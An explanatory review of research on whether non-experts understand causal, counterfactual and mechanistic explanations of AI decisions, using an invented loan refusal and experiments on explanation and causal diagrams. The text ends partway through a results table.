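# Do lay users understand causal and mechanistic explanations of AI models, and when do explanations overload them?

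## What kinds of explanation can be given of an AI model, and what counts as understanding one?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that builds methods for showing why or how an AI system produced a particular output. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had an explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Modern models are harder to explain because a neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Many XAI methods therefore leave the model unchanged and run a second algorithm that describes its behaviour afterwards.

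Lay users, or non-experts, often read these descriptions. They use an AI system or are affected by its outputs, but have no training in how such systems work. The usual example is a bank customer with a refusal letter. Whether she understands the letter depends on the kind of explanation it contains and on what "understand" means. Researchers have measured understanding in several ways, and these measures do not always agree.

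### One refused loan, explained five ways

Dana, an invented applicant, asks a bank to lend her £12,000. The bank's model uses her application form to compute a score from 0 to 100 and approves anyone who scores at least 50. The average applicant scores 62. Dana earns £24,000 a year, has held her job for six years and paid three bills late last year, and she scores 41.

| Kind of explanation | Wording for Dana's loan |
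|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Late payments −14, income −9, loan amount −3, time in job +5. |
| Causal explanation | The model refused the loan because Dana made three late payments. |
| Counterfactual explanation | If Dana had made one late payment instead of three, the model would have approved the loan. |
| Similar past case | Last year the model also refused an applicant with a similar income and four late payments. |
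| Mechanistic explanation | Early parts of the network combine late payments and loan size into an internal signal for financial strain. For Dana this signal was strong, and a later part of the network turned it into a lower score. |

All five can be true at once, and they commit the bank to rather different things.

A feature attribution gives each input feature (each entry on the form) a number for how far it pushed this one output up or down. *Causal SHAP* (2025) writes this as a mapping from an applicant $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a model $f$ to $n$ numbers, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to $f(x)$. Shapley values, a popular way to compute these numbers, come from cooperative game theory. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) explains that the features are the players, and they share the gap between this prediction and the average one.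 Dana's gap is 41 − 62 = −21, the sum of her four numbers. The −14 for her late payments is an average over many ways of combining the features, so removing those late payments would not necessarily raise her score by 14 points. It also doesn't show what would have got her the loan.

A causal explanation is a statement that an output occurred because of some factor. It names one factor and omits others, such as Dana's income, which also lowered her score. It also gives no threshold, so Dana cannot tell from it whether two late payments would have been acceptable. Causes are harder to identify when two factors are each sufficient. If the late payments and the loan amount would each have led to rejection on their own, removing either one would still leave Dana without a loan. A simple test of whether removing one factor changes the outcome would then find no cause.

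A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would have differed had an input been different. This supplies a threshold for one set of changes, but there are usually other changes that would also have altered the output. An accurate counterfactual can therefore be used to hide another. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a much smaller loan would together have brought approval. The bank doesn't disclose that the model would also have approved the same person as a man.

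An explanation that gives a similar past case leaves Dana to work out which resemblance mattered. The other applicant also had late payments, but may have lived in the same town too.

The mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps by which the model produced its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a philosophers' phrase for this, "explaining why by explaining how". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such parts inside trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists them as features (meaning internal features, not entries on a form), circuits and learned algorithms, but notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. The version in the table is much tidier than a real one. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, says the field has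 succeeded at finding causes inside models, but that nobody can follow billions of low-level parts, so someone has to group them into larger units that people can understand. "Financial strain" would be one such unit, and its label is a researcher's interpretation. Even when the label is right, the explanation does not tell Dana what to change.

### One decision or the whole model

Every explanation in the table is instance-level, or local, meaning that it concerns one output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. For the bank, this could be a list of weights that apply to every applicant, or a decision tree that first splits applicants by whether they have more than two late payments.

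Dana's explanation does not amount to a global one. Her late payments may have counted so heavily against her only because her income is low, and the same three late payments might change nothing for an applicant with a high income. Global explanations, however, are often simplified stand-ins for the model. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained small neural networks to judge wines and mushrooms and then explained them to participants through a linear formula or a decision tree. They chose global explanations on the ground that people tend to reason with one set of rules for all cases rather than make up new rules for each. That is reasonable, but even a person who learns the tree perfectly will be wrong about the network wherever the two give different answers.

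### Where the cause sits

The "because" in Dana's letter can refer to a cause in the input, inside the model, or in the world outside the bank. Her late payments are a cause in the input, since changing only that entry on the form changes the output. The strain signal is a cause inside the model, since blocking it would raise the score even with the form unchanged. In the world outside the bank, late payments may not cause anybody to default. Losing a job may cause both, with the late payments coming first. The model can still usefully lower the score for late payments, because an early sign predicts about as well as a cause does.

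Most predictive models learn associations in data, and ordinary training does not distinguish the causes of an outcome from signs of it (Tešić and Hahn, 2022, *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*). Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions a customer might ask, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". They add that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction "crucial but easily overlooked".

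Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, has a worked example, also about loans. An applicant gets the loan when

$$\text{income} + 5 \times \text{savings} > 225{,}000.$$

In a simple loan example, savings equal three tenths of income plus an initial deposit, and everyone with savings above 1,000,000 rents a safety deposit box. Every applicant in the records who had a box got a loan, so a model trained on those records may learn that a box means approval. "Approved because she has a safety deposit box" would accurately explain that model's decision, but it would be useless as advice because renting a box doesn't increase anyone's savings. Raising savings to 45,001 would guarantee the loan at any income.

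Beckers also uses the example to show how a correct causal statement can mislead its reader. An applicant with an income of 50,000, a deposit of 25,000 and savings of 40,000 easily qualifies for the loan. If told that the income and deposit suffice, the applicant may conclude that the savings no longer matter, spend 20,000 of them, and lose the loan. Beckers therefore proposes that a causal explanation should also name what must not change.

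This reflects a difference in how fields use the term "causal explanation". Psychologists tend to apply it to any "A because of B". Many computer scientists reserve it for cases with an explicit causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that set each one's value from the others, like the loan rule above. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to such a model, roughly as a fact that the listener is not yet sure of and that, if true, would be an actual cause of the outcome. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) also defines an explanation only relative to a stated causal model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves "causal" for attributions that use causal relations in the real world, and calls those that consider only the model's inputs "interventional".

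Karimi goes furthest, arguing that every question XAI tries to answer is causal, and offers a proof that the true causal model suffices to answer them all. The proof shows less than it seems to, because Karimi defines an accurate answer as one that matches the true causal model.

Researchers use "mechanistic" just as inconsistently. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any statement of the form "x happened because y happened", such as a car stopping because it ran out of gas. That explanation describes no internal steps, so in the table's terms it is simply causal. Experiments that compare explanations for lay users generally use "causal" in the broad, psychological sense. They often write the cause as an IF-THEN rule, a practice that *Features of Explainability* (2022) traces back to expert systems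 such as MYCIN.

### Five tests of understanding

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird held that understanding something means having a working model of it in the mind. Researchers call this a mental model. It is a person's own picture of how a system behaves, and they use it to predict what the system will do. Researchers can't inspect mental models directly, so they set tasks that should be easy for someone with a good one.

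The most common test of understanding is forward simulation, in which participants see a new application and predict the model's decision, which is hidden from them. In a second test, participants reason about a changed input. Some experimenters alter the application themselves and ask for the new output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had participants pick one attribute and move a slider as little as possible until they thought the decision would flip. A third test is whether people can spot the model's errors, which experimenters usually infer from when participants follow the model and when they overrule it. In a fourth, participants describe the model's rule in their own words. The easiest measure to collect is perceived understanding, in which people rate how well they think they understand the model. The illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate their grasp of how something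 works until they have to explain it, can inflate these ratings.

A person can easily pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose Dana's brother has watched the model decide twenty applications and concluded that it refuses people who rent their homes. The model does not use housing status, but most of the renters he saw also had late payments. He may predict the next twenty decisions quite well, and he will probably feel that he understands the model. But he will give the wrong rule when asked, and he will wrongly expect a refusal for a renter with a spotless record.

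In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some people could predict a simulated AI's classifications without being able to state its rule. They showed 200 participants wavy curves, each with a coloured band over the stretch that the AI had supposedly used to sort the curve into class A or class B. A peak in that stretch meant A and a valley meant B. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Among the 51 participants whose bands were fully correct, average accuracy was 69%, against 50% for guessing, though some did very well and others stayed near chance. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 right. Of those 23, 12 named the correct rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

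Self-ratings were also unreliable when the explanations were inaccurate. Baer and colleagues shifted the bands shown to some groups so that they covered only part of the relevant stretch. In the group with 55% overlap, accuracy fell to 52.5%, and nobody got more than 15 of the 20 right. Still, 37% of that group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with correct bands.

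The mismatch between people's predictions and their descriptions may be partly noise, since a rule about squiggles is hard to put into words and the researchers had to code very short answers. Noise less easily explains why people who were close to guessing were confident.

### Knowing the task, knowing the model, knowing where it errs

These tests also have different targets. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, went through 32 studies that had measured understanding with numbers, and sorted the behavioural measures by three things a person might know. (They left out subjective measures, including cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands of limited working memory.) In the loan case the three look like this. Knowing the task means knowing who would in fact repay, a function $f$ from applicants to true outcomes. Knowing the model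 means knowing whom it approves, a second function $g$. Knowing the model's error means knowing for which applicants the two come apart:

$$z(x) = 1 \text{ if } f(x) \neq g(x), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Forward simulation and changed-input tests measure knowledge of $g$. Studies that score the joint decisions of a person and an AI measure knowledge of $f$, and studies of well-placed trust measure knowledge of $z$. A good result on one kind of knowledge is weak evidence of the others. For example, an experienced loan officer may know who repays ($f$) but have no idea what the software will do ($g$).

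Chen and colleagues then argue that explanations alone can improve only knowledge of the model. Existing methods compute an explanation only from $g$. If the reader has not seen the model's decision, the explanation carries information about it and can help her guess it. Once she has seen the decision, the explanation alone cannot help her judge whether it is right. The theory assumes that the model's output is already the best guess it can make from the input, so the explanation cannot provide a better one. A reader with no ideas of her own about the task can do no better than follow the model.

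They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. When an explanation highlights "basketball" in a text that the model has labelled as sport, the alien learns that the model connects this string with that label, but not what sport is or whether the label is right.

An explanation can help people find a model's errors only if they bring their own intuition about the task, a term Chen and colleagues use broadly enough to include knowledge. They may then see that the model relied on something irrelevant, or that it counted a relevant factor in the wrong direction. If Dana's letter cites three late payments and she knows she made one, she has found an error. This matters because loan applicants, as Chen and colleagues note, may care most about the model's errors, which they would like to appeal.

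The argument sets an upper limit for a perfectly rational reader and does not predict what real readers do. It also applies only to explanations based on the model alone. Chen and colleagues suggest adding facts about past accuracy, for instance that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on a certain word. Such a fact would help even the alien.

They also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone saw a prediction, which the researchers had made up, and a highlighted feature as its explanation. One group saw the features' real names, age and education, while the other saw "feature A" and "feature B", which left them little intuition to use. The group that saw the real names agreed with the AI 54.32% of the time, compared with 70.64% for the other group. Half of the predictions contradicted common sense about education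 and income, so people who saw the real names had good reason to disagree.

A narrower comparison better isolates the effect of the explanation. Among the 70 people who held the expected intuitions, agreement with the same predictions was 90.71% when the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% when it highlighted age. All these figures measure agreement, not correctness. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly test their theorems, but it does show people using their existing beliefs to judge an explanation.

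### Who the lay users are

The participants in these studies were mostly paid online participants and students. Chen and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only adults in the United States whose first language was English. The median participant finished in a little over three minutes and received $0.60. Gyevnar and colleagues used the same site for both of their samples, of 54 and 382 people. Tešić and Hahn also used it, and their first experiment had 93 native English speakers from the UK and Ireland, 74 of them women. Bin Rawshan and colleagues first studied 24 undergraduates, whose average age was 22, and then ran a larger study with 340 participants.

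Some of these people are not strictly lay users. Baer and colleagues required at least a bachelor's degree, and 66 of their 200 participants reported a technical background. If anything, samples like this should overstate how well the general public copes with a chart or a list of weights, because the participants are educated, at ease with screens and used to following instructions. People with little schooling or poor English hardly appear in them.

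Motivation is harder to judge. None of these participants had been refused a loan. They were predicting labels for curves and mushrooms, or advising a fictional friend called Tom about his salary, for a small fee, and they had good reason to finish quickly. A real applicant might read her letter five times, but she might also be too upset to take it in, or care only about whether she can appeal. A twelve-minute session on Prolific can't show how she would respond.

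## How well do people use causal and mechanistic knowledge in everyday life?

People interpret an explanation of a model's decision using habits of reasoning they formed on everyday things such as zippers, illnesses and bank balances. Psychologists have tested these habits on familiar topics that require no knowledge of AI. They found that people know less about mechanisms than they think, and that correct causal information does not reliably improve their decisions.

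### Rate it, explain it, rate it again

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University published the experiments that gave the illusion of explanatory depth its name. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 7 on such a scale means a complete mental blueprint and a 1 means little more than a vague image. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. Next, they answered a question that depends on knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock or how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. Finally, they read an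 expert's explanation.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to write the explanation, and lower still after the question. After reading the expert's explanation, they judged that their original understanding had been shallow, though they now felt better informed. In a later calculation from two of the studies, the drop was 0.49 standard deviations, about half the typical spread in the ratings.

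Ratings fell more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. A likely reason is that people can immediately tell whether they know a capital, while a half-known mechanism can feel familiar until they have to put the steps in order. General boastfulness is a less likely reason, because it should have inflated all of these ratings alike. Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015) quotes a passage from the paper reporting that warning participants about a coming test made the fall smaller but did not remove it.

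The evidence so far compares one self-rating with another. Other studies compare what people say they can explain with what they can do. In an international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, over 70% of respondents thought they could explain climate change, but only 41% could pick out the accepted account from three options. The gap was much smaller for healthy nutrition, where over 70% said they could explain it and at least 63% chose correctly. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, cite a study in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. They add that people don't need to know this to ride a bicycle or to work out that a loose chain is causing a problem.

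### Why the first rating is so high

The question "How well do you understand how a stapler works?" is ambiguous, and Zemla and Corral suspected that people partly answer the easier question of whether they know how to use one. They asked 329 students to rate their understanding of 41 pictured devices. Half the students saw each device whole, and the other half saw it opened up or taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 when the parts were visible, and ratings were lower with visible parts for 40 of the 41 devices. The students who saw the parts felt they understood less, even though they had, if anything, more information about the mechanism. In a second experiment, true-or-false questions about mechanism similarly led to lower ratings than questions about function. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational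 Processing*, likewise argue that people judge their understanding by function before they explain a device and by mechanism afterwards.

This confusion can't fully explain the illusion, because the illusion also appears with earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates. Rozenblit and Keil found a slightly larger effect for devices, but the difference was not quite statistically significant, and they considered the confusion a small factor.

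Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanatory understanding as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. The traditional account of the illusion builds on this. People have a rough theory of what kind of thing they are dealing with, and they mistake it for knowledge of the details. Someone who can name the disasters that go with climate change may feel able to explain what greenhouse gases do to infrared light. People may also count knowledge that belongs to others. Zemla and Corral cite evidence that people rate their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they hear that scientists understand it, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI will strengthen this tendency. (Researchers have since found the illusion with explanations of AI systems too.)

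Hasty judgement is another possible cause of the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor tested this by having 262 students rate their understanding of events in their country's history while holding dot patterns and syllables in memory. The heavier memory load had no direct effect on the illusion. In exploratory analyses, however, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion.

The fall in ratings is also hard to interpret, because explaining one subject can lower people's ratings of their knowledge of another. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which people who had tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. The fall is usually attributed to people finding gaps in their knowledge of the subject they explain, but writing about zippers cannot have shown them gaps in their knowledge of snow.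 Perhaps the effort makes people more modest in general, or stricter about what a 5 means. Either way, the size of the fall is a poor measure of how far someone overrated their knowledge of one particular subject, and the survey and the bicycles are safer evidence that people overrate themselves at all.

### What a thing is for, and how it works

Functional explanations, unlike mechanistic ones, explain something by its purpose, and they appeal to people from an early age. In *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018) give the example of children agreeing that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch on them, an explanation that most Western-educated adults reject.

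Whether people explain a property by its function or its mechanism affects where else they expect to find it. For example, a flower might smell strongly because its petals make a certain chemical, which is a mechanistic explanation, or because the smell attracts bees, which is a functional one. Someone who thinks of the chemical should expect the smell in other flowers that make it, while someone who thinks of the bees should expect it in other flowers that need bees. Tania Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne tested this in 2014 with unfamiliar species and artefacts, giving every participant both the functional and the mechanistic facts. People who explained a property by its function tended to extend it to things that shared the function. The link between explaining a property by its mechanism and extending it to things that shared the mechanism was weaker.

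Researchers in Keil's laboratory write that children and adults are notoriously poor at learning, remembering and applying mechanistic detail. They still defend teaching it, because learning about a mechanism can give people a better sense of how complicated something is, even after they forget the details. AI explanations might have a similar, modest benefit if readers come to see that a decision was more complicated than a one-line explanation would suggest.

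The mechanistic explanation of Dana's loan mixes the two kinds. The name "financial strain" describes what the internal signal stands for, while the rest describes how the network computes and uses that signal. If the laboratory results apply here, Dana will remember the name but forget the rest.

### One cause or several

A patient with a fever and a rash may have one disease that causes both, or two unrelated diseases. People tend to favour the single cause, and they are often right. If each of the two diseases affects one person in 100, and they occur independently, only one person in 10,000 has both. A single disease that always produces both symptoms is then more likely, unless it affects fewer than one person in 10,000. People make a mistake if they still favour the single disease when it is that rare.

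This preference also has exceptions. *Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023) reviews research in which it depended on the type of system and on how complex people thought the system was. People often want a complicated explanation for something they regard as complicated. They also judge one large causal model to be more complete than several smaller models of the same system. Some readers could therefore find a one-line reason for a refused loan evasive, even if it is accurate. But these findings are about which explanations people like, and an explanation people like doesn't necessarily help them choose well.

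### Correct information, worse choices

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether causal information improves people's decisions. The 1,718 participants advised Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight and still see her friends. They could recommend a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends or watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight. Some participants saw only the question. Others also saw standard guidance on managing weight, either as a short text or as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

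Without added information, 88.8% of participants chose the diet, compared with 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. The difference between text and diagram could easily be chance, but people did significantly worse with either one than with no added information. A repeat with new participants gave similar results (89.1%, 81.3% and 77.4%).

Most of the lost answers went to the weekend walk, whose share rose from 9.1% to 14.5% with either format. The share choosing to avoid friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4% with the diagram. Both choices are understandable because physical activity does affect weight, although one short walk a week is less than the recommended amount, and the diagram showed an indirect route to weight through friends. Participants seem to have matched a cause in the material to an option without considering how much difference that option would make.

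The results for diabetes looked different. Participants advised Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and usually meets his friends for hamburgers. Among people without the disease, a diagram raised correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among people who had it, correct answers fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, but those groups contained only 13 and 10 people and the fall was well within chance. When Zheng and colleagues reran both questions, the diagram lowered the share of people who felt very confident about Jane from 82.6% to 69.5%, but raised it from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without diabetes who were advising Bob.

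In the last experiment, causal information lowered the share of correct answers to a question about retirement savings from 70.3% to 58.0%, whether or not people had experience with such choices. On a new diabetes question, people without the disease did about equally well with causal information (66.1% correct) and without it (68.9%), so the earlier benefit was not reliable. Among people with type 2 diabetes, all seven who saw no causal information answered correctly, compared with five of the twelve who saw it.

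The same participants answered questions about invented subjects: a conveyor belt with coloured switches, robots that make music when they see certain lights, and aliens who plant thoughts in each other's minds. They got 79.2% right on these with text and 81.0% with a diagram, compared with 57.5% and 65.2% on the two real subjects, so people can follow arrows and plus signs.

Every invented question came with causal information, since participants could only have guessed without it. There was no baseline for comparison, so the results don't show that causal information harms people on familiar subjects but helps them on new ones. On a familiar subject, people often have a decent answer already, and new information can lead them to abandon it.

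Zheng and colleagues think the difficulty lies in combining the new information with what people already believe. They doubt that experienced participants ignored the information, because those participants spent as long on the questions as everyone else. People who ignored it would also have scored the same as people who never saw it.

### Small diagrams and large ones

Kleinberg and Marsh noticed that the diagrams in their earlier study included causes irrelevant to the choice people had to make. They then compared large diagrams with versions cut down to the one path that led to the correct answer. They first tested weight again, using a large diagram based on a British government map of the causes of obesity. They then tested twelve topics, including income tax, house buying and job satisfaction, using large diagrams with 12 boxes and 12 to 16 arrows each. The table gives the percentage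 of correct choices for the experiments in which the researchers decided what each participant saw.

| Experiment | No diagram | Relevant path only | Relevant path plus a little extra | Large diagram, path highlighted | Large diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weight | 68.3 | 84.1 | – | – | 68.1 |
| 2: twelve subjects | 59.0 | 72.5 | – | – | 60.4 |
| 3a: weight | 65.4 | – | – | 75.7 | 61.5 |
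| 3b: twelve subjects | 65.8 | – | – | 81.1 | 65.1 |
| 4: twelve subjects | 54.0 | 74.6 | 63.3 | – | 58.6 |

People never did significantly better or worse with the large diagram than with no diagram. They did much better with the small one. Colouring the relevant path orange in the large diagram also helped, clearly in experiment 3b, although in 3a the advantage over no diagram could have been chance.

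The most surprising result came from Experiment 4, in which Kleinberg and Marsh added just two boxes and two arrows to each small diagram. The additions were true and should have helped participants rule out a wrong answer, but correct choices fell by 11 points, to a level that did not differ significantly from having no diagram.

However, a diagram that contains only the path to the correct answer is partly a hint, and whoever draws it must already know that answer. Another question in the first experiment suggests how strong the hint can be. It asked what Daniel should do to lose weight, and the small diagram showed a chain from food advertisements to diet to weight. Without a diagram, 96% of participants told him to add vegetables to his weekend recipes and 1% told him to fast-forward through the commercials. With the small diagram, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% chose fast-forwarding.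 Kleinberg and Marsh treat both answers as defensible.

### Did the diagrams clash with what people believed?

Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that people have trouble working out which part of a diagram matters for their decision. The main alternative explanation, which came earlier, is that people struggle to reconcile a diagram with their own beliefs. For instance, someone who doubts that alcohol affects weight may not know how to use an arrow from alcohol to weight.

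Their argument against the alternative relies on the highlighting. Colouring a path orange neither adds nor removes a cause, so any conflict with a person's beliefs should remain, yet choices improved. This evidence is good but not decisive, because the instructions told participants that orange marked the most important information, which may have led some of them to put their own opinions aside.

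The results for invented topics are stronger evidence that a large diagram can be less useful than a small one even when it doesn't conflict with people's beliefs. In the first experiment, participants also answered questions about an alien dance contest, a topic on which they had no prior beliefs, using diagrams with exactly the same structure as those for weight. Their accuracy was 81.4% with small diagrams and 62.6% with large ones, a gap of about 19 points, compared with 16 for weight.

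When Kleinberg and Marsh highlighted the relevant path in the large alien diagram, accuracy was 62.0%, not significantly different from the 56.2% without highlighting. If finding the right path were the only obstacle, highlighting should have helped here as well. They don't explain this result.

Responses to Jane's question are also evidence against a clash between the diagram and participants' beliefs. Nearly nine in ten participants already thought she should eat well, and the diagram supported that answer. Those who switched chose other causes from the same material, which looks more like distraction than contradiction. The loss of confidence fits either explanation, because people can become less sure when they encounter a contradiction or when they see more options.

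The questions about Jane and Bob differ in more than familiarity. Zheng and colleagues deliberately gave the diabetes question a simpler diagram, and its correct answer, a chicken salad followed by a bike ride, combined two of the causes. The diagram may have helped people without diabetes because it suited the question so well.

The remaining evidence for the belief account is the comparison between people with and without type 2 diabetes. Given the same question and diagram, people with the disease scored 50.0% and people without it scored 86.6%. Years of managing a disease could plausibly make a generic diagram harder to use. But across the two experiments that reported this group separately, only 22 people with the disease saw causal information, which is far too few to settle the matter.

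### The information people want

In their fifth experiment, Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose how much information to see before each of the twelve questions: none, "just the basics", the basics plus a little extra, or everything. Participants chose the basics 42% of the time, the little extra 23%, nothing 21%, and everything 14%. So they usually did not want all the information, but more than half of their choices were for something other than the version that worked best.

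When people chose their own diagram, accuracy was 80.2% with the basic diagram, 77.0% with slightly more detail, 69.7% with full detail and 64.6% with no diagram. Some of these differences may reflect who chose which option. The basic diagram still came first, as it had when the researchers assigned the diagrams. The slightly more detailed one was now only about three points behind, which could be chance. Perhaps people who ask for more detail are somewhat better at using it.

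Participants were most confident when they chose without a diagram, averaging 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 when they had the large diagram. More confident participants were also slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.15). This link is weak, and because participants rated their confidence after answering, the difficulty of the questions may have affected their ratings. Still, it is a concern for anyone who plans to offer explanations only on request, because people who decline them may do so out of misplaced confidence.

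All of these participants were advising fictional people. Kleinberg and Marsh note that people deciding for themselves may rely more on their own circumstances and preferences and less on the diagram.

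## Do statements of cause help people predict what an AI will decide?

A short causal statement, such as "refused because of three late payments", does little to help people predict an AI's next decision. In the experiment that measured this most directly, people who read such statements got 61.4% of their predictions right, compared with 59.0% for people who read no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counterfactuals helped people predict slightly better than causal statements did, and people liked them much more.

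### "Why" and "why not"

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) compared kinds of explanation for systems that sense what is going on around them and respond to it. According to the summary in *Features of Explainability*, people predicted and diagnosed a system's behaviour better with "why", "why not", "how to" or "what if" explanations than with none. The "what if" explanations, which are counterfactual, didn't help appreciably more than the others.

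That would be good news for anyone writing refusal letters, but later experiments have found smaller effects, or none.

### The drink-driving app and its chemical twin

*Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* (Celar, 2023) compared counterfactual and causal explanations in four experiments with more than 700 people. About half learned about SafeLimit, an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Its inputs are the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol consumed, time spent drinking, and whether their stomach was full or empty. The rest learned about ChemSafe, an app that predicts whether a chemical is safe to handle.

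For ChemSafe, Celar kept SafeLimit's numbers and logic but changed the labels. Units of alcohol became pH, body weight became an "occupational exposure limit", and a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC50 or EC10, a code that few people outside chemical safety would recognise. Here is one matched set of explanations.

| | SafeLimit | ChemSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. | The chemical would have been unsafe if it had had a PNEC rating of EC10. |
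| Causal | Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. | The chemical was safe because it had a PNEC rating of EC50. |

In the first experiment, 177 people read 16 cases, each with the app's decision and one explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases without explanations. Participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful than the causal statements, but they predicted equally well and were equally confident after either type.

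The subject made a much bigger difference. Out of 16 cases, people got about 66% right when the subject was drinking and about 56% right when it was chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. The drinking cases were hard because Celar had picked people whose blood alcohol was close to the limit. Accuracy would presumably be higher on everyday cases, such as a large man who has had half a pint.

### When the app is wrong

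Two further experiments suggest that people had mostly not learned how the drinking app made decisions, even though it looked easier to learn. Celar reversed every decision and explanation, so that the app might clear someone *because* they drank on an empty stomach. After 16 such cases, 184 new participants predicted what the app would decide next. Their predictions matched its decisions in only 42% of the cases about drinking, the more familiar topic, compared with 52% of the chemical cases. Another 186 people made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, and these matched in 43% of the drinking cases and 53% of the chemical cases. In both experiments, people were still more confident about drinking than about chemicals.

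A 42% match with a reversed app is a 58% match with the correct one, only eight points below the 66% in the first experiment. Seeing sixteen wrong decisions, each with a wrong explanation, had therefore changed people's predictions only a little. They seem to have used what they already knew about alcohol to predict what a sensible app would say. In Chen and colleagues' terms, they substituted knowledge of the task for knowledge of the model. This works as long as the model behaves sensibly. If Dana's brother did the same with the bank's model, he would wrongly predict the decisions that don't make sense, which are the ones that most need explaining.

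The chemical results are a better guide to what a newcomer learns from explained decisions, because ChemSafe is fictional and neither version of it is more correct than the other. After sixteen explained cases, people matched one version 56% of the time and the other 52%, which is a small gain. Even that gain may not come from the explanations, because none of the four experiments had a group that saw the decisions without explanations.

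### Would you drive?

The remaining experiment gives the most support to counterfactuals. Celar asked 173 people to imagine that each new case described themselves and to say whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. A decision counted as accurate if it agreed with the app. Accuracy was 63% for drinking and 57% for chemicals, and this time people who had read counterfactuals did better than those who had read causal statements, a small but statistically significant effect. Celar concludes that when people make their own decisions, there is no longer a mismatch between what they find helpful and what helps them.

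The results for individual cases make this less convincing. The counterfactual group did better on eight of the 16 cases and the causal group on six. The counterfactual group agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often than the causal group when it was safe to go ahead, and about 8 points less often when it was unsafe.

One interpretation is that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual does this when the real outcome was good ("would have been over the limit"), and a causal statement does it when the real outcome was bad. But participants saw no explanations next to the cases they were deciding, and each group had earlier read explanations of both good and bad outcomes. A simpler possibility is that reading counterfactuals made people more willing to judge a case safe. Participants were cautious overall and were much more accurate on unsafe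 cases than on safe ones. If people start out too cautious, becoming slightly less cautious can raise their score even though they distinguish safe from unsafe no better than before. They would also judge more unsafe cases to be safe, which is a serious drawback in an app about drinking and driving.

### Compared with no explanation

The SafeLimit app came from an earlier experiment by Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne, which did have a control group. In *Features of Explainability*, 127 people judged whether 40 drinkers were over the limit and saw the app's answer after each one. They then judged 40 new drinkers without seeing the answers. One group read causal statements alongside the app's answers, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A second group read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units. The control group read only that he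 was over the limit.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

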